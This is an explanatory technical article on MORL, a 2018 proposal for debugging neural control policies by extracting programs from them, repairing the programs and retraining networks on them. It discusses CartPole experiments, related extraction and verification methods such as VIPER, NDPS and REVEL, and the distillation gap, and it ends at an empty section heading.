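# Debugging Learned Control Policies by Extracting, Repairing and Relearning Programs

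## Background: policies, programs and specifications

A control policy is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For instance, a robot arm's policy might set the torque of each motor based on the arm's position and speed. Engineers write many policies by hand. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its behaviour scores well. A neural policy can perform very well, but its behaviour depends on all the weights at once. This makes it hard to inspect, and when it fails there is no single line to correct. One proposed remedy is to translate the network into a short program, correct the program, and train a network on the corrected version. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) first described this idea in full, under the name MORL, in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*.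 MORL draws on ideas and terms from reinforcement learning, programming languages research and formal verification.

### Control as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes control as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R, transition dynamics T, a distribution ρ₀ of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the policy picks an action based on the current state, and the dynamics determine the next state, possibly at random. The reward function assigns each step a number, which is higher for outcomes the designer prefers. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the policy needs no memory of how the system got there. A policy π may be deterministic, with one action π(s) for each state s, or stochastic, with probability π(a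 | s) of taking action a in state s.

The return is the total reward that a run collects. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the return from step t onward as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

so that a discount factor below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Since the starting state, the dynamics and the policy may all involve chance, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. What a learning algorithm maximises is the expected return, the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

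CartPole, a balancing task that goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson in the 1980s, is small enough to illustrate all of these ideas. A pole is attached by an unmotorised hinge to a cart on a frictionless track. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page of the software library that distributes the task, lists four state variables: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The state would not be Markov without the two velocities, because a snapshot of a leaning pole does not show whether it is falling or recovering. The policy must push the cart left (action 0) or right (action 1) with a fixed force at every step. Each episode starts with all four variables at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12° (0.2095 radians) from the vertical, when the centre of the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4, or when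 the episode reaches its step limit, which is 200 in version v0 and 500 in version v1. Each step earns one point, so the step limit is also the maximum score.

### How a neural policy learns

A neural policy for CartPole takes the four state variables as input and outputs a probability for each push. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) compared their trees with a standard network that had two layers of 64 units. With four inputs and two outputs, such a network has 4,610 adjustable weights, none of which individually corresponds to anything about the cart or pole.

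A policy gradient method improves such a network by running it and seeing what happens. In REINFORCE, the classical example, the current network controls the system for a whole episode and draws its actions at random from its own probabilities. For each step the algorithm then computes the return Gₜ that followed, and changes the weights w by the rule

w ← w + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, w),

where α is a small step size and the gradient term is the direction in which a change of weights most increases the probability of the action just taken. An action that came before a high return becomes more likely, and one that came before a negative return becomes less likely. In CartPole all returns are positive, so the bare rule reinforces every action, good or bad, and merely reinforces those before long runs more strongly. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return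 from that state, so that only better-than-usual actions gain. The updates remain noisy, because returns vary a good deal between episodes, and the guarantee for REINFORCE extends only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change of weights improves. TRPO and PPO, two widely used successors, limit how far one update moves the action probabilities. PPO does so by giving no further credit once the probability of an action has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent.

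Imitation learning needs no reward. It needs an oracle, a policy whose actions serve as correct answers. Behaviour cloning records the oracle at work as a list of M state-action pairs and fits the network to that list, as in any other supervised learning problem. For discrete actions the usual loss is

−(1/M) Σⱼ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ, w),

which is small when the network assigns high probability to each action that the oracle took. For continuous actions, such as a torque, the squared distance between the two actions takes its place. The weak point is the data: the list covers only states that the oracle visited, and small errors can carry the network into states for which it has no examples, where it errs more.

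Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to deal with this. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning on the oracle's own runs. In each later round, the learner controls the system, the oracle supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and training on all the pairs collected so far produces a new policy. The final result is the policy that does best in validation. DAgger requires an oracle that can supply the right action for arbitrary states. Human experts find this tedious, and sometimes hard, because they must name the action without being in control. A program or a network can supply actions immediately, so DAgger suits translation from network to program and back.

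### Policies as programs

A programmatic policy is a short program or decision tree that a person or a solver can read. Each test in a decision tree compares one state variable with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. Following the branches from the first test, the root, leads to a leaf, which holds the action for that state. The tree below is a lightly rearranged CartPole program from *LangProp* (2024), which presents a framework in which a large language model writes and revises control code.

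```
def policy(x, v, theta, omega):
    if theta >= 0.1:       # pole leans clearly right
        return 1           # push right
    elif theta > -0.1:     # pole nearly upright
        return 0           # meant as "do nothing"
    else:                  # pole leans clearly left
        return 0           # push left
```

Anyone who knows the task can find the fault by reading the program. The middle branch uses action 0 as rest, but in CartPole action 0 pushes the cart left. The program keeps pushing left under a nearly upright pole, which tips the pole to the right. It pushes the other way only once the lean has reached 0.1 radians, almost half the lean the task permits. The program's mean score was 9.9 out of 500. A similar fault in a network's 4,610 weights would show up only as a low score.

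The hard thresholds that make a tree readable also prevent ordinary gradient training. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.1001 leaves the action unchanged in almost every state, so the derivative there is zero, and at the threshold itself the action jumps from one value to the other. Vos and Verwer point out that changing a single decision node can also change a very large share of a tree's predictions. This is why a policy is kept in two forms, a network for gradient descent and a program for reading and editing.

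Which programs count as candidates depends on a domain-specific language, or DSL, a small programming language built for one kind of task. Decision trees for CartPole form a very small one, with a grammar of two lines:

```
program  ::= left | right | if variable <= constant then program else program
variable ::= x | v | theta | omega
```

The legal policies are exactly those that the grammar generates, so the choice of language limits which policies can be found. After optimisation, the *LangProp* program computed one control signal for the pole and another for the cart, compared the two, and scored 500 out of 500. The tree grammar cannot express this comparison exactly, because each of its tests involves only one variable, but a large enough tree can approximate it. A richer language can express better policies, but it also creates a larger search space and often leads to longer programs.

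### Rewards and specifications

A reward function gives each step a number, and training pushes the average total up. A specification is a precise statement of what the policy must or must not do, which a given run either satisfies or violates. For version v0 of CartPole one natural specification is

s₀ ∈ [−0.05, 0.05]⁴ ⇒ ( |θₜ| ≤ 0.2095 and |xₜ| ≤ 2.4 for every t from 0 to 200 ).

This means that from every permitted starting state, the pole stays within 12° of the vertical and the cart stays on the track for the whole episode. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the temporal logics roboticists use for such statements. In these logics, the condition in brackets becomes □(|θ| ≤ 0.2095 ∧ |x| ≤ 2.4), where □ means "always" and ∧ means "and".

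Even in this toy problem, a policy can meet the reward standard and still violate the specification. *Balancing a CartPole System with Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2020) applies the customary standard for solving v0, an average of at least 195 points over 100 consecutive episodes. A policy that scores 200 in 95 of them and drops the pole at step 100 in the other five meets that standard exactly but violates the specification five times. Even a perfect average would not prove that a policy satisfies the specification, because a hundred episodes sample only a hundred starting states and the formula covers all of them.

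A specification may also include a property that the reward doesn't measure. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network on a cart-pole task and extracted a decision tree from it. The tree scored the full 200 points, which only required keeping the pole from falling, but neither policy was stable in the control engineer's sense, meaning that the system settles back to its goal state over time. A policy can also meet a specification without doing its task, as when a parked car satisfies "never collide" but makes no progress. A useful policy generally has to earn a good return and meet its specification.

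### Verifiers and SMT solvers

A verifier checks a policy against a specification, using a model of how the system responds to actions. It returns either a proof that every run of the model satisfies the specification or a counterexample, which is a concrete state or trajectory on which the policy violates the specification. On hard problems it may run out of time and return neither. Such a machine-checked proof is called a certificate. It applies to the model, so if the model is bad, the certificate may be worthless for the real machine. Falsification tools only search for counterexamples, and Manganaris and colleagues note that failing to find one does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the specification.

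Many verifiers leave the hard part of verification to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a logical formula with unknowns, which may include arithmetic over real numbers, and returns either values that make the formula true or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. To prove a property, the verifier gives the solver the property's negation, which describes a failure. The property is proved if the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

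Bastani and colleagues did this with the solver Z3 for a cart-pole controller that had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. The controller was a tree with one test and two leaves, which was enough for a full score. The unknowns in the formula were the states of the system over the first ten steps. The constraints required the first state to lie in the box of permitted starts, each later state to follow from the previous one under the tree's chosen action, and the pole to lean too far at some step. Any solution would have been a counterexample, giving the starting state and the path to failure. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that there were none. The proof covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, and it relies on a linear approximation of the physics that is good only while the pole is close to upright.

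### Program repair

Program repair in ordinary software changes a faulty program so that it meets a criterion of correctness, either a set of tests or a specification. The change should usually be small so that whatever worked before still works. Some automatic methods generate candidate patches and run the tests on each. Others replace a suspect constant or expression with an unknown and use a solver to find a value that satisfies all the constraints. This can be a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, or a more general SMT solver. As a precedent for the first approach, Bhupatiraju and colleagues cite a search for patches by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidate programs. For the second, they cite a system that generates feedback on students' programming assignments. A patch that meets a full specification is correct as far as the specification goes,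 but a patch can pass a set of tests and still be wrong on inputs that the tests leave out.

The faulty CartPole tree could be repaired the same way, by treating the threshold 0.1 and the action in the middle branch as unknowns and searching for values that satisfy the specification. A policy is harder to repair than a sorting routine because it runs in a loop with a physical system, where a bad push may cause a failure many steps later, whereas a faulty sorting routine returns a wrong list immediately. Judging a patch to a policy therefore requires a simulator or a model of the dynamics as well as the program.

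### The four-step cycle

The cycle starts from a neural policy πₜ. Extraction finds a program Pₜ in the chosen DSL that picks approximately the same actions. Repair, by hand or by solver, turns Pₜ into a program P′ₜ that meets the specification or no longer has a known fault. Imitation uses behaviour cloning or DAgger to train a network π′ₜ, with P′ₜ as the oracle. Fine-tuning improves π′ₜ by policy gradient, which yields πₜ₊₁. The cycle repeats until the policy performs well enough and satisfies its constraints.

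## The MORL proposal and its CartPole experiment

Bhupatiraju and two colleagues, all then at Google Brain, presented MORL at a 2018 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The name is short for "mixed optimization for reinforcement learning", because the method improves a policy partly as a network and partly as a program. Elsewhere, MORL usually means multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies for several goals at once.

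### The case for two representations

Two methods for turning a network into a program already existed. VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, extracts a decision tree, and PIRL searches a DSL for a program that behaves like the network. The user can read or verify the resulting program, but neither method provides a way to repair the policy if verification fails. Bhupatiraju and colleagues proposed adding a repair step.

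The cycle of extraction, repair, cloning and fine-tuning starts from a randomly initialised network π₀. The extracted program must act approximately like the network in every state, or at least in a sample of states. Repair may remove faults or add desired behaviour. A user may stop after cloning if the network already meets the required performance or safety bounds. The authors did not explain how the user would establish a safety bound for a network, which is a gap because the difficulty of checking networks was a reason for extracting a program.

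The main argument for keeping two representations is that gradient descent needs a network and repair needs a program. Bhupatiraju and colleagues also conjectured that optimising in both forms would help learning escape local optima. This is plausible for decision trees, because editing one leaf can reverse the action across a whole region of states, whereas TRPO allows only a small change in the action probabilities at each update. An edit could therefore skip bad policies that a gradient method would have to pass through. A person who inspects the program in every round also keeps some understanding of how the policy works.

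The authors listed four ways a policy might improve: becoming safer, easier to interpret, more sample-efficient or closer to prior knowledge. Their experiment deals with sample efficiency, which is how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Three trees and their clones

Bhupatiraju and colleagues used CartPole-v0, where the maximum score is 200, to ask whether program repair leads to faster convergence and whether a programmatic representation helps people find better repairs. They trained a poorly performing initial policy, which they called Worst, and represented it as a decision tree of the kind that VIPER produces. They were inconsistent about where this tree came from. They wrote in the method description that they assumed an existing extraction tool and did not explicitly attempt extraction, but in the experiment description that they extracted the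 tree from the policy. They gave no figure for how closely the tree matched the network, so the experiment provides no evidence about extraction.

They then edited the tree by hand. The first edit produced a tree they called Intermediate. It made the cart move in the same direction as the pole, which brings the cart back under a leaning pole. Further manual debugging of Intermediate, which they did not describe, produced a tree called Near-Optimal. Each of the three trees then served as the oracle for a randomly initialised network, which learned by behaviour cloning for 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data). TRPO fine-tuned each clone for 25 episodes. An "episode" here was a batch of ten trajectories of up to 200 steps, so each clone's fine-tuning used at most 50,000 steps of experience. The table gives the average rewards.

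| Tree | Program | Network after cloning | Network after 25 episodes of TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| Intermediate | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Near-Optimal | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

Hand editing produced by far the largest gains. The first edit multiplied the program's score by eleven, and later changes raised it to the maximum, all without training.

Cloning lost part of this gain. The Intermediate clone scored 66 against its program's 104, a loss of more than a third, and the Near-Optimal clone scored 15 points less than its program. The Worst clone scored 1.36 points more than its program, but this difference means little because both policies drop the pole almost at once. Bhupatiraju and colleagues wrote that they could reliably imitate the program, which is hard to reconcile with the Intermediate clone's loss. They did not investigate the cause, but behaviour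 cloning usually lacks examples outside the oracle's own runs, which would explain it. A network can also outperform the policy it is trained on. In *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020), a network did so on a CartPole task with the target raised to 100,000 steps, after training on a discrete policy, one that divides the state space into a finite number of cells.

Fine-tuning raised the Worst clone's score by 28 points and the Intermediate clone's by 13, though the Intermediate clone remained well below the 104 points of the program it was cloned from. The Near-Optimal clone, whose source program scored 200, fell from 185 to 176.8. Neither of its scores reached the usual standard of 195. The authors reported no measure of spread, so the drop may be chance. A policy so close to the maximum also has little to gain from an update, and an update based on only ten trajectories can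 easily make it worse.

### Does repair speed learning tenfold?

Bhupatiraju and colleagues concluded that TRPO takes "an order of magnitude longer" to converge to a near-optimal policy from Worst than from the policies initialised after repair. They ran the fine-tuning for 250 episodes and plotted learning curves averaged over five runs. They did not say which score counts as near-optimal or how many episodes each network needed to reach it.

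The result depends on the choice of threshold. If the threshold is 175, the Near-Optimal clone reaches it before fine-tuning begins, so its learning time is zero and the ratio between the two learning times is meaningless. If the threshold is 195, the clone still hasn't reached it after 25 episodes. Its score is also lower then than at the start, so the reported averages give no evidence of fast learning from this starting point.

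Intermediate provides a fairer test because its clone still had most of its improvement left to make. After 25 episodes the clone scored 79 points and the unrepaired network 39, but the unrepaired network was improving about twice as fast. At constant rates, the unrepaired network would have caught up after roughly 67 more episodes. Learning curves are seldom straight, so this is not a forecast, but it does mean that the reported averages don't support a tenfold speed-up from the partial repair.

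Counting learning time in episodes also favours the repaired networks. A CartPole trajectory normally ends when the pole falls. If that was the case here, ten trajectories at the start of fine-tuning gave the Worst clone only about 106 steps of experience and the Near-Optimal clone about 1,850, so the gap in learning time would be smaller in steps than in episodes. The episode count also leaves out the 15,000 epochs of cloning and the time a person spent editing the trees.

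The results do not support the conjecture about local optima either. TRPO improved the Worst clone during its first 25 episodes without any repair, and the claim about speed assumes that TRPO eventually reaches a near-optimal policy from that poor starting point.

### The missing control

Bhupatiraju and colleagues did not report training a freshly initialised network with TRPO, which is how someone would get a CartPole policy without MORL. This is the most important control missing from the experiment. The Worst clone is a poor substitute because it starts below the level of random behaviour. *Emergent Models* (2026) puts the average score of uniformly random actions at about 20 to 25, while Worst averaged 9.28, close to the score of the faulty *LangProp* program. TRPO may also be slow to improve a clone of such a policy, because cloning pushes the probability of the program's action towards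 1 and the other action is then rarely tried. A fresh network would typically try both actions often.

A comparison run of PPO in *LangProp* gives some indirect evidence of how a fresh network would have done. It converged after about 80,000 steps on the 500-step version of the task. The Near-Optimal clone used perhaps 45,000 steps in its 25 episodes and ended below 195. If the threshold is 195, a tenfold advantage over ordinary training would mean that a fresh network needs more than 450,000 steps on the shorter version. That seems unlikely, although PPO and TRPO are different algorithms and the settings differed.

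A second control, a network cloned from a CartPole rule written without looking at Worst, would test whether extraction and repair contributed anything. The Near-Optimal edit supplied the solution to the task, and a network that imitates a perfect program will tend to do well whether the program began as a translation of a bad policy or was written from scratch. A person could give even the advice behind the first edit, to move the cart towards the side on which the pole leans, without reading any tree.

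*RLang* (2022), which presents a language for giving partial knowledge to learning agents, shows that such advice can help without extracting a program from a failed network. The experiment gave REINFORCE a simple hand-written CartPole rule based on the pole's angular velocity. A mixing weight, which started at 0.7 and shrank by 1 per cent at each update, combined the rule with the network's own policy. The learner with the rule started ahead of one using REINFORCE alone and kept improving.

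Later work on CartPole shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic loop that verifies a decision tree, finds regions of states that lead to failure (counterexamples), fine-tunes the tree on episodes that start there, and verifies it again. The average number of steps for which the tree could be proved safe rose from 63.8 to 92.7, a gain of 28.9. An otherwise identical control loop that used only the ordinary starting states gained 21.4, so about three quarters of the improvement could be achieved without the counterexamples. The counterexamples mainly made the improvement faster, with two rounds of fine-tuning instead of the control's ten. All these averages are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory.

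### What the experiment left out

Bhupatiraju and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the repaired programs by hand and had used only the simplest form of each step. They expected automatic repair and verification to be more efficient on complicated tasks, but did not try either. They also did not complete a second round of the cycle, which would have meant extracting a new tree from the fine-tuned network and repairing it. Instead, they simulated repeated repair by editing the Intermediate tree again. It remained unknown whether a program extracted after fine-tuning would still be readable or still contain the earlier repair.

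They also left their question about human insight unanswered. The authors made all the repairs themselves, and no comparison group had to suggest improvements without seeing a tree. It is reasonable to think that extracted programs can help people correct a policy, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later edited extracted tree programs to correct misaligned behaviour on Atari games in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

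Safety was one of the motives for MORL, but the experiment used no specification or verifier. The scores still put a lower bound on the failure rate, because a CartPole-v0 run earns fewer than 200 points only if the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The clone's average of 185 means that at least 7 per cent of its runs failed in this way. After fine-tuning, the figure was at least 11 per cent. The program the clone learned from averaged 200.0 over 25 runs, so its good behaviour did not fully carry over to the network.

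The program's perfect average does not prove that it is safe. König and colleagues took six tree policies that scored at least 490 out of 500, three of them extracted with VIPER, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. Their verifier can raise false alarms, so they also searched for real failures. For one of the VIPER trees, 12 out of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure before step 200, a fault so rare that a test of 25 runs would almost certainly miss it.

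Bhupatiraju and colleagues ended by suggesting another use of the cycle, which they did not test, in which the program represents the reward function instead of the policy. They thought this could make inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour, easier to interpret or verify. In CartPole, for instance, an inferred reward program might give points for an upright pole and ignore the cart's position. An editor could then add a penalty near the ends of the track. Such a program may be easier to judge than a policy because it specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it. However, a proof about the reward program would not be a proof about the policy, since a learner trained on the corrected reward could still behave in ways the editor did not foresee.

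### Successors and near relatives

No paper published by late 2026 appears to run all four steps of MORL with the repair step automated. One could have been missed, since a successor might use different terms and the shared abbreviation makes the literature harder to search. Existing methods automate some of the steps and leave out others.

Some methods, such as *LangProp* and POLIS, work on programs alone. POLIS, presented in *Can You Improve My Code?* (2023), uses local search to optimise existing programs for a given objective. Neither method is designed to train a network on the improved program. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) alternates between gradient steps and programs, but it is designed to improve performance, not to repair a fault.

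More recent work on automatic repair tends to avoid converting between network and program. König and colleagues apply PPO directly to a decision tree, so they need neither extraction nor cloning. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues use controllers that learn by gradient descent but can be converted exactly to Boolean circuits. They patch the circuit and leave the controller unchanged outside the targeted regions of the state space. They object to retraining because it alters the policy globally and may introduce new failures. This objection applies to both the cloning and the fine-tuning in MORL.

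In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes and repairs a network's weights without gradient descent, and a model checker computes how well each version satisfies a requirement. In one run, a repair based on a dataset of optimal actions raised the network's accuracy to 98.4 per cent but made it violate a requirement to keep a fuel reserve. After a further repair guided by the model checker, the network met the requirement again. MORL could have the same problem, since a network can agree with its oracle in nearly every recorded state and still violate the specification.

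The method most similar to the full cycle is REVEL, introduced in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) to keep a policy safe throughout training. REVEL starts from a hand-written program and a proof that the program is safe. A randomly initialised network learns to imitate the program, for example by DAgger, and gradient updates then improve the network. During this phase the program serves as a shield. If the network proposes an action that could, in the worst case, lead outside the region covered by the proof, the program acts instead. REVEL then searches for a program that it can prove safe and that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible. This program becomes the shield for the next round.

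REVEL automates extraction, cloning and fine-tuning, and repeats them. It has no separate repair step because the safety requirement restricts the search for a new program, so the search never produces a program with a known fault. The finished policy also differs from MORL's because it consists of a network and its shield.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems and included a variant that kept the hand-written program unchanged throughout. Full REVEL outperformed this variant on four problems, two of them by a wide margin. However, its search for new safe programs took an average of 87 per cent of the training time on the eight problems without very simple safety properties.

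## Extracting a program from a neural policy

VIPER and PIRL, the two extraction methods Bhupatiraju and colleagues mentioned, both treat extraction as imitation learning with the network as the oracle. Gradient descent cannot fit a decision tree or a program, so each method must search for a good one another way.

### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER on DAgger: the network labels the states that each successive tree reaches, and VIPER fits the next tree to a sample of all the pairs collected so far. The way it draws this sample is its main change to DAgger. DAgger counts every wrong action as one error, but some errors cost far more than others. When the pole in CartPole is upright and still, either push is harmless. When it leans 11° and is still falling, the wrong push ends the episode. VIPER measures this cost with the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from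 taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from following the network throughout. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the return that the worst available action would lose. States enter the sample with probability proportional to this weight. A network trained by policy gradient has no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of its action probabilities. The weight is then large wherever the network gives some action a very low probability, which need not be where a mistake is expensive.

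CART, a standard algorithm, fits the tree from the root down. At each node it tries the available variables and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates the actions. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group of states is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of states with action k. It is 0 when all states have the same action and 0.5 when they are split evenly between two actions. CART never goes back to change an earlier test, so it can miss a smaller tree that would work just as well.

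Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which a learner that minimises disagreements with the best policy would choose a policy that earns nothing over one that earns nearly the best reward. The states form a row, and the best policy walks left and then steps down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best one only in the state where it should step down, but it earns nothing because it never takes that step. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it collects a reward only slightly smaller than T at the other end.

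They also proved a performance bound for the weighted version of DAgger. If J is the expected cost (the negative of the return), T the length of a run and ε the weighted training error, then after enough rounds one of the learned policies π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + a term that grows at most slowly,

where π* is the oracle. The corresponding bound for ordinary DAgger multiplies Tε, with ε now an unweighted error, by the most that a single wrong action can cost. In CartPole that can be nearly the whole episode. The proof needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it supports the idea of weighting but gives no guarantee for VIPER itself.

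The weighting produced much smaller trees on Atari Pong, where the tree took the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image. VIPER reached the maximum score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. The advantage may not be general, since on the same game the weighting did not help INTERPRETER, the extraction method that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues published in 2024. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but argues that they still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

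A tree's structure also makes it quicker to verify than a neural network. At five random Pong states, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the state could change before the tree picked a different action, which took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to check a network policy at four of these states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

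Bastani and colleagues then looked for failures in a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, because they could write down its physics exactly. The network and a 31-node tree extracted from it both scored perfectly in 50 test games. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample for the tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may oscillate and miss it. After they added one condition at the top of the tree, Z3 proved that the tree never loses from any permitted start.

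### NDPS and program sketches

Verma, Murali and colleagues wanted programs that could do arithmetic and use past sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they called the general problem PIRL and proposed an algorithm for it, neurally directed program search (NDPS). The user supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the outline of the program and leaves parts of it open.

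They tested NDPS on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their sketch consisted of PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering, with optional conditions for switching between them. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up multiples of three quantities: the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The search had to find the numbers in the controllers and the switching conditions.

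NDPS begins by recording a lap driven by the network. It generates a pool of programs that act similarly on the recorded sensor histories, tries them on the track and keeps the one with the highest reward. From there it works by local search. It lists program templates with a structure close to the current program's, shorter ones first, and fits the numbers in each template. The best candidate is the program e that minimises

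Σₕ ‖e(h) − network(h)‖,

the total distance between the two policies' actions over all recorded histories h. Verma and colleagues chose this objective because it is simpler than the reward, which adds up the effects of many actions over a long run.

Each time the search finds a new program, NDPS drives a lap with it, asks the network for the right action at every point and adds the results to the histories. The program may steer into a wall that the network never approaches, and the network's own laps contain no advice for that situation. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. One of the programs it found for acceleration comes to this, in simpler notation:

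```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error  = target - rpm
accelerate = (3.97 * error
              + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five_errors
              + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors: engine speed and the car's distance from the middle of the track. The table gives lap times for NDPS, the network, and versions of the search with one component removed.

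| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without switching conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without new histories | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on the harder one. When either the new histories or the sketch was left out, the search never produced a program that could finish the race. The switching conditions made almost no difference on the easier track, where a single PID controller for each action was enough.

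The program drove better than the network in unfamiliar conditions. On four tracks that neither policy had trained on, the network crashed every time and the program finished every race. When the two sensors that the program relies on failed half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and the program crashed after 1,976. Verma and colleagues attribute the program's advantage to the sketch, which restricts the search to smooth controllers. If they are right, that advantage came from knowledge people put into the sketch, not from the network. They proved some properties of the program, for instance that acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps when engine speed has been nearly constant, but they did not prove that the car stays on the track.

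*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* later compared its own method, PROPEL, with both VIPER and NDPS.

### Local search over program edits

NDPS depends on a good sketch. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) instead describes a method that needs only a list of typed functions and constants. It removes one expression from the current program and tries every replacement of the right type up to a fixed depth. For example, a number can replace another number, but not a true-or-false condition. The replacement may contain the removed expression, so the program can grow a little each round. The method keeps the candidate that best imitates the oracle, then runs it to collect new states, as in DAgger.

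Searching in small steps takes much less computation. In a test on randomly generated programs, one search to depth five tried about as many candidates as twenty rounds of search to depth four.

The main experiment used a pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. After four rounds of imitating a neural policy, the search found a program that could do this:

torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

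Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The program is short but hard to read. Its outer functions only produce two constants, because cos(exp(1)) is about −0.91 and cos(exp(−1)) is about 0.93. The torque is therefore −0.91 sin θ when ω is greater than 1 − exp(2 cos θ), and 0.93 sin θ when it is smaller. By round 56 the program had grown to 121 function calls and arguments. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better, so the earlier program is better for debugging.

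The search can miss the right program even when the language can express it. In another experiment, the oracle was a hand-written program in the same language. After ten rounds, the search had found a program that imitated it well but had not recovered the original.

In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) instead required programs to reproduce every action in a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, starting with stretches of three actions. They left extracting a complete policy to future work.

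### The distillation gap

A program extracted from a neural network may not reproduce the network's policy exactly. In CartPole, for example, suppose the network has learned to push right whenever θ + 0.1ω > 0, where θ is the pole's angle in radians and ω is its angular velocity. A decision tree with one threshold can test only one of these two variables.

We can count the disagreements over 90 states, which combine ten angles (±0.01, ±0.03, ±0.05, ±0.07 and ±0.09) with nine angular velocities (0, ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8). The best tree with one threshold pushes right when θ > 0. At θ = 0.01 it is wrong for the four negative velocities, because the pole is already swinging back fast enough. It is wrong for three velocities at 0.03, two at 0.05, one at 0.07 and none at 0.09. By symmetry, the negative angles add the same number of errors, so the tree is wrong in 20 of the 90 states.

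The effect on control is easy to calculate from CartPole's standard constants and the small-angle approximation. The pole starts at rest, leaning 0.05 radians (about 3°).

| Policy | Pushes right when | Disagreements | Pole at step 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | θ + 0.1ω > 0 | – | within 1° of vertical |
| Angle tree | θ > 0 | 20 of 90 | past 12°, episode over |
| Velocity tree | ω ≥ 0 | 25 of 90 | leaning about 3° |

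The angle tree keeps pushing the same way until the pole has crossed the vertical, and by then the pole is moving fast. The pole's swings grow from 3° to 5° to 10°, and the next one ends the episode. The linear rule is still balancing the pole at that point. This loss of performance is called the distillation gap, and it arises because the program cannot fully represent the network.

Adding a test of ω to each branch of the angle tree reduces the disagreements from 20 to 12. No finite tree can match the rule's sloping boundary everywhere, but a language that allows weighted sums, such as the one in the NDPS sketch, can express it exactly.

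The velocity tree differs from the rule more often than the angle tree does but controls the pole better, at least for these 39 steps. One of the CartPole programs that NDPS found is similar. It compares the pole's angular velocity with the sum of recent cart positions and does not use the angle. The NDPS programs scored 183 or 143 out of 200, depending on how the search fitted the numbers, and the network scored 198.

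### Recent measurements

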